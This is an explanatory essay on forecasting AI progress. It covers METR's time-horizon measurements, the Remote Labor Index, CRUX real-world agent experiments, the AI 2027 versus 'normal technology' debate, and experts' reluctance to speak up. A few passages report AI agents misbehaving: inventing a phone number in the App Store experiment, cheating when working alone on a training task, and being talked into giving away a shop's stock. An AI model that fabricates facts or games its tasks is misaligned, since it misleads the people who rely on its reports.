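The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. That is a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation. The chart covers only public models, and the companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

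### Objections, and METR's answers

Nearly all the tasks involve software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things that people do in 16 hours. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, although much of the data was less robust than METR's own. This is a good answer to the charge that AI is improving only at software, but it doesn't establish the horizon for a particular job.

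A more damaging criticism is that the tasks are too clean. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and lists differences from real work that METR itself had pointed out. A program must be able to grade every answer, no task involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Kwa and colleagues had tried to test how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. However, even the messier tasks were ones a program could grade. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

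The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason for these weak results is that companies now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. That is much easier when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

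Witkin also complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. On the two suites with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the failures don't count toward a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

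So the growth rate of the horizons is much more certain than their length, as Kwa and colleagues also concluded, because a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon together. The growth rate also matters more for a forecast. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach month-long tasks 3.3 doublings later, which is about a year at the present rate.

METR has also been running out of long tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the model's horizon, and in January it admitted that few were left for the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. By May, METR had added a warning that any measurement above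 16 hours was unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study took.

Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. This reasonably explains why there is no 99% figure, but a buyer who needs 99% reliability still has no measurement of the horizon at that level.

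As a last objection, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has evenly spaced steps like a thermometer's, so nobody can say whether ability is growing exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) shows how uneven METR's steps are, using results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

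This seems to weaken the sceptics' case. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly across the easy stretch, and about eighteenfold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, across the hard one. So the recent gains may be more impressive than they look on the chart, though the wide interval around the 12-hour estimate makes it hard to say by how much.

### The same measure inside AI companies

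AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their researchers' own work, a measure that comes closer to real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

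In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such data with METR's scale. He finds that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and he says the gap is growing. Richard Hanania, who doubts short timelines and thinks AI is a normal technology, uses Naam's comparison in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's and similar trends.

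Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the project. When it tested models on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make the changes than the people who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced staff, a task it rates at two hours could take 10 to 36 hours by METR's measure.

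Reliability may explain the rest. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, but they suggest that the agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail and barely more reliable on short ones.

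METR and Naam could both be right about the trends they describe, and which trend matters depends on what is being forecast. A 50% success rate on longer and longer tasks could speed up AI research a lot if researchers can quickly spot and discard failed attempts. A company that wants to use AI's work without checking it cares about the trend at 80% success or higher.

### What a saturated test means

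*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. It matters most when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything on it. Models could get the same high score because they have the ability or because the test covers less than its name suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why a test tends to become narrow. For a computer to grade a task, someone has to specify it precisely, and a company can then train a model on tasks specified the same way. Some benchmark platforms also serve as training platforms. Test questions leak into training data too, directly or in close paraphrase. And a model can learn habits that raise its score but make it less useful, such as always guessing when it doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice medical question, which would be dangerous in a clinic.

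Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. An agent that could do the task may fail because a website requires proof that it is human, or because it reaches a limit on how many requests it can send. Testers who have to run hundreds of tasks can't give each one the budget and help an agent would need to perform at its best.

Anyone who wants to know why a test is saturated therefore has to look at evidence from outside it. Software maintainers have done this for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems graded by automated tests, and found that they would reject many of the AI solutions that pass. In separate work, several of the same researchers found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. Both results support the narrow reading, at least in part. If the maintainers had accepted nearly all the solutions, the sceptics would have had to concede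 part of their case.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids some of these problems. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

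Someone who expects transformative AI within years will cite how fast the score rose, more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The test used work that people had paid for, so the usual objection that the tasks are artificial has much less force here. But the score can't keep rising at that rate for two more years, because it can't exceed 100%, and the remaining projects may be hard in ways that the early ones weren't.

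Someone who expects slow social effects can accept all of this. Fable 5.2 still falls short on almost three projects in five. Freelance projects are also the kind of work easiest to hand to a stranger, because the client has already written down what they want. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, which it compares to what a new hire or contractor could do. Most employees spend much of their time on work that nobody has spelled out in this way.

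The result is harder to reconcile with the view that current methods lack something essential. People who hold this view can correctly say that a single project doesn't require an agent to keep learning over months, but they should then say which kinds of paid work do require it, and expect scores on those to stay low.

The index also shows how poorly one measure predicts another. Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a week, yet it matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

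### Open-world evaluations and CRUX

Kapoor and colleagues propose adding a different kind of test, called an *open-world evaluation*. An agent gets one long, messy task, preferably in the real world, and people study in detail what it did. They may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The aim is to find out what AI can do at its best, before that level of ability becomes cheap and common.

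Others had already run such experiments. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop, which lost nearly all its revenue in the first phase through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving everything away.

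In April 2026, Kapoor and his co-authors launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to do this regularly. Its 17 members come from universities, government, industry and nonprofits, and differ in what they expect from AI. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, are the best-known proponents of the "normal technology" view. They discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, whose timelines are much shorter than theirs.

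In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides the coding, which was the easy part, the agent had to put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review it didn't control. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account and a developer account, and told it this was an evaluation. Two dry runs came first, and setup took about eight hours of human work.

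Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in an essay version that the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes, at a cost of about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and nearly all of the $1,000 total went on checking the approval status every few minutes. Partway through the wait, the agent found a way, without being asked, to cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

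The AI made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, so someone had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the team discovered only later. People intervened five times, but the other four were due to Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

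People with short timelines can take the experiment as proof that an agent can deal with a real institution from start to finish. Those who expect slow effects can reply that 45 minutes of AI work was followed by ten days of waiting for a human institution. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

One success is also weak evidence about how often an agent would succeed. An agent that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing on its first attempt. Such experiments can't rank models either, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do. Repeating the test later doesn't give a fair comparison, because an agent with internet access may find somebody else's solution online, and more solutions are posted every year.

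Human help makes the results harder to interpret. When Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a CRUX member, had agents try to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer, they failed and cheated when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Whether that counts as something AI can do depends on how much the human contributed. Judging the result also takes expertise, and the records of a long run can be far too large for anyone to read in full.

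Testing AI on real tasks doesn't by itself make people agree on what the results show. Reactions to both Carlini's compiler and a web browser that the company Cursor built with hundreds of agents were sharply divided. Kapoor and colleagues think this was because it wasn't clear what either project was measuring. The projects were very impressive as demonstrations that agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but much less impressive as software for people to use. Users complained that the compiler couldn't compile even the standard beginner's program out of the box.

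### What could move both sides

The two sides would have to agree on what a result means before they see it. Before a CRUX run, for instance, each side could write down its likelihood ratio for a success. If the ratios differ greatly, the sides probably disagree about the test and can look for a better one before paying for the run.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the work. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so ErnestScribbler could test the trend. CRUX releases its agents' logs. OpenAI's success rates come from real work, which makes them more relevant than METR's or CRUX's results, but people outside the company can't examine the tasks or redo the estimates. So a sceptic may suspect that the tasks were easy, and someone with short timelines may suspect that the requests were badly written.

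METR has tried a measure that is open to inspection and closely tied to actual AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human and an AI get the same improvement for their money. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Dollars also have the even steps that Lewis finds missing in other measures.

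The human figure used for comparison, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed, is uncertain because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's estimates. Using that figure, the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster when it could spend up to $10,000. Much stronger models have come out since, and METR could test them with the same starting point and budget. Before it does, Naam and the people who extrapolate METR's chart could each publish the number they expect.

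## Rival accounts of how capability becomes change in the world

Even if METR and Naam agreed on how long a task AI can finish, people would still disagree about how that ability would change the economy. Two texts from April 2025 give the best-known accounts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses human abilities within about a year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades.

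### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, takes place mostly inside AI companies. The project divides AI progress into stages. A company has an *Automated Coder*, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead define it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* if it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The next stage is AI that can match the leading human experts in almost any kind of mental work, followed by *superintelligence*, which is far better than they are. In the scenario, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027.

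How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on whether it automates all of it. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research then goes five times as fast, because the human part still takes a fifth of the original time. At 95%, it goes 20 times as fast. People stop limiting the speed only when AI does everything, and the remaining limits are then computing power and the length of experiments. So the account predicts moderate acceleration for a while and then a very steep rise. The last human contribution may well be *research taste*, the judgment about which ideas are worth trying.

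AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI can transform the world even if most of the economy is slow to adopt it, because adoption by AI companies, governments and the military matters most. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can use each new model immediately. Once they have superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The team admits that factories and robots are harder, but doesn't expect them to cause a long delay.

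### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of technology in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through the economy. In their account, AI has its effects at the end of this process, and every stage has limits on its speed. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan gave an example, a measure and the main limits for each stage.

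| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliability, and the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

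Benchmarks measure only the top row, so a higher score need not mean that anything has changed in the other three.

The historical case for slow effects is fairly strong. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity later and by less than scholars had believed, with the gains coming only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) reports. One reason is that even a fast-growing industry adds little to total growth while it is a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 2% of an economy and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points. The other reason is that people had to reorganise their work. Workers had to move into factories to use steam power, and factory owners had to rebuild their production lines to use electricity.

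The stages also affect one another. According to Narayanan, AI has now learned most of what it can from the internet and has to learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, co-written with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two ways this would slow development. Developers have to wait while a system collects experience in the real world, and people may not want it tested on them in the meantime. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Better cars could drive in more places, which produced better data and then better cars, but each round had to be safe, and the process took over two decades. By contrast, AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

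### Where the accounts part

Both sides think that people and organisations will adopt today's AI gradually. They disagree about whether AI research has to wait for that. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't prevent superintelligence if companies can automate research in their own data centres. But if better AI requires experience from those workplaces, automated researchers will soon run short of it.

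The AI Futures Project responds to the self-driving example by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently from its data, and a more efficient learner would need far less. This is a good reason not to assume that such progress must take two decades, but it doesn't show that automated researchers would find a more efficient learner. Driving is also easier to practise than economic policy or drug testing, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to require experiments on people and organisations.

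The facts about current adoption are also in dispute. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures measure different things. The number of doctors who have ever asked a chatbot matters if a single question can change a treatment, but the effect on productivity depends on how often they ask and what they do with the answer.

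The two sides also disagree about which question matters most. The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement and complains that the normal-technology essay treats it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying it. For them, the main question is how quickly people and institutions can change. Either side can therefore win the argument it considers central without changing the other's mind.

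### A pilot study that located the disagreement

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot to test where forecasters disagree, and published it soon after the release of GPT-5. They asked eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, how their estimates would change if AI did well on hypothetical tests of research ability.

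The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The organisers measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute grows fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

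The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, a 2.5-fold increase in odds, so the groups almost agreed. A test of day-long research tasks wouldn't have brought their forecasts closer, since many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

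Experts and superforecasters who agreed about acceleration still disagreed about its consequences. The participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close.

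These numbers allow a rough division of the disagreement.

1. The experts' chance of an extreme event was at least 36 times that of the superforecasters.
2. Their chance of a threefold acceleration was 2.5 times as high.
3. If extreme events could happen only through such an acceleration, the 2.5 would account for part of the 36, and a factor of at least 14 would remain.

That remaining factor is disagreement about what fast AI progress does to the world. The calculation is crude, because a pandemic can happen without AI and multiplying medians is imprecise, but the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. The participants' explanations also support it. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

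The exact figures aren't very reliable, because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But the result fits the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor well. A better test of AI research ability could settle much of the argument about acceleration while leaving most of the argument about society unresolved.

### Why a new model need not change anyone's mind

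Many readers adopted the normal-technology view after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers might not have understood it. The view predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about it. A model release has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much the same releases whether or not the view is right.

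This is consistent, but readers may suspect that nothing could count against the view. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core claim very weak and, to many readers, almost tautological. They attach no probabilities to it. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they decline to describe it, because they think writing such scenarios is meaningful only within the other worldview. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows AI to develop gradually into something like AGI and take over much of human work within a few decades.

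Still, the view rules some things out. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also accept that the view will have failed if, within the next decade, companies develop and deploy AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. And although self-improvement isn't their crux, they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, so by Bayes' rule achieving it would be evidence against their view.

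So the view can be refuted, but mostly with evidence that comes late. The economic indicators in the last row of Narayanan's table are the last to change, and if the *AI 2027* account is right, they may not change until superintelligence already exists. A government that waited for them would then have no time left to prepare.

*AI 2027* has a similar weakness. When a predicted event doesn't happen on time, the date can be moved without changing the causal story, as happened during 2025. The earliest part of that story to check is the claim that progress speeds up when AI does more of the research.

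### What the two sides agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for a strong disagreement between the two sides about the next few years, and were surprised not to find one. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, lists 11 points of agreement.

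The most important point of agreement concerns *strong AGI*, which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until then, because people will move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs, and other bottlenecks will limit the pace of research. They also agree that things wouldn't be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

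Both sides also agreed that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably by the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably share human aims, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures. They also thought governments should build up their own expertise and watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement, which they considered dangerous.

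Most of the long-term dispute remained unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on the environment as well as the system, so nobody could build it in a laboratory just by scaling up language models. The *AI 2027* team thinks current developments are leading towards it. The two sides also disagree about how much benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness at work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team expects that the remaining flaws will probably be fixed within ten. Both sides wanted measurements that would show early which future is coming, and said they were working on some.

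One of the shared expectations already looks wrong. The statement predicts that in early 2029, AIs will not be able to independently discover new science. In November 2026, Claude and Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. Hardly anyone reading the statement in 2025 would have guessed that it allowed for such a proof, though one can still defend the prediction by arguing that mathematics isn't science or that a human took part.

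The prediction has held up better in AI research itself. In tests by CRUX, the project that gives agents long, messy tasks, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading agents. So AI can still fail at research when people have to judge whether the work was worth doing, even if it can make a historic discovery when a computer can check the answer.

Agreement between these two opposing groups is weaker evidence for a forecast than it may seem, because they follow the same benchmarks and both underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics.

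### How the two sides have moved since

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland. Not all rows use the same milestone, so only those that do are comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
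| About the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In 2025, the AI 2027 team moved its dates later because of events and improvements to its model. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They later raised the figure to 75%.

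By April they were moving their dates earlier again. METR's new data showed time horizons doubling faster than the forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The revision is awkward because it changes what a measurement means after a striking result.

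Forecasts based on time horizons have another weakness, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows which horizon would amount to full coding automation, or whether any would. They therefore began to rely more on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor was 2 in August 2026, that an Automated Coder would require 20, and that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, the uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the threshold in the spring of 2028. The method is easy to follow, but it depends heavily on how accurately programmers judge their own speed.

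The link that matters most to the *AI 2027* account is AI speeding up AI research. On November 5, METR published a report on this effect at Anthropic, which its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying there. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

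Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so they no longer share the joint statement's expectation of early 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. In their AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation feeds back into AI research, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

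They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and half of these reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. METR's estimate was so unlikely under the model that there is good reason to doubt the estimate as well as to revise the model, and the team did look for what had gone wrong with the model. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, in which case AI's share would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Treating 1.7 as known therefore makes the new dates look more certain than they are.

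Others who take the report seriously have drawn more cautious conclusions. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that naive extrapolation would mean superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are making revisions they should have made months ago. OpenAI found only a small acceleration on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam points out that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success have lengthened far more slowly since June than *AI 2027* predicted.

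METR's report also contains some evidence for bottlenecks. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress had only about doubled. Part of the difference is surely exaggeration, and part is timing, because the newest model had existed for only a fraction of the year. The rest suggests that something other than the employees' speed limits the research. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress.

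Narayanan and Kapoor's side has changed its emphasis more than its forecast. On the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a research organisation devoted to AI's bottlenecks. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is largely consistent with the original essay, which already called electricity both transformative and normal. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability.

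Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of self-improvement has changed more. They hardly discussed it in 2025, but measuring progress towards it now comes first on their research agenda. They object that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and they plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended research. If reviewers start accepting papers written by these agents, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to take the *AI 2027* account of research much more seriously, though not necessarily its account of the effects on the rest of society.

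Kapoor and colleagues have also begun to treat bottlenecks as problems to solve. A sceptic can answer the prediction that AI will soon cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. They think the analysis should start with that obstacle, and they ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, and how to rethink the institutions that regulate it. This makes their forecast less definite, because the speed of AI's effects then depends partly on whether governments take their advice.

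## Private evidence, incentives and the reluctance to speak first

Outsiders learn experts' views mostly from their public statements, but experts don't always say publicly what they think. Some fear looking foolish, some have money at stake, and many of the best-informed work for companies that keep most of their evidence secret.

### The smoke-filled room

A well-known psychology experiment suggests how strongly other people's calm can affect someone's reaction to a possible danger. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, piped in smoke through a vent, and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and some sat with two other students who knew nothing about the experiment.

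| Who was in the room | Reports of smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two passive actors | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students on their own, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups. In most groups nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough.

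Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts quotes the psychologists' account, in which the students who stayed said they had decided that there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't say that they had been embarrassed, and nearly all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others. Latané and Darley proposed that each student took the others' calm as a sign of safety, while the others were doing the same.

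The effect seems to depend on the danger being unclear. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which it disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where having others present could even make people more likely to step in. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents. People can easily recognize a fight, but what looks like smoke might be steam. AI progress is more like the smoke, since experts disagree about what it means.

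### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in 2017. He pointed out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would ignore the smoke walk out when the alarm rings. He thought they do this because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking frightened.

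He argued that no AI result short of AGI itself would do the same, because people can always explain a result away, often with good reason. The first impressive AI achievements will tend to be on tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than it had seemed.

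Yudkowsky also didn't expect experts to see AGI coming. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also described a conference panel where most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that confident predictions of a distant AGI didn't come from any real model of progress, and that people waiting for an alarm would not get one before AGI arrived.

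Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. She suspects that alarms in places like student dormitories work largely through authority, because residents who stay will have to argue with the university police.

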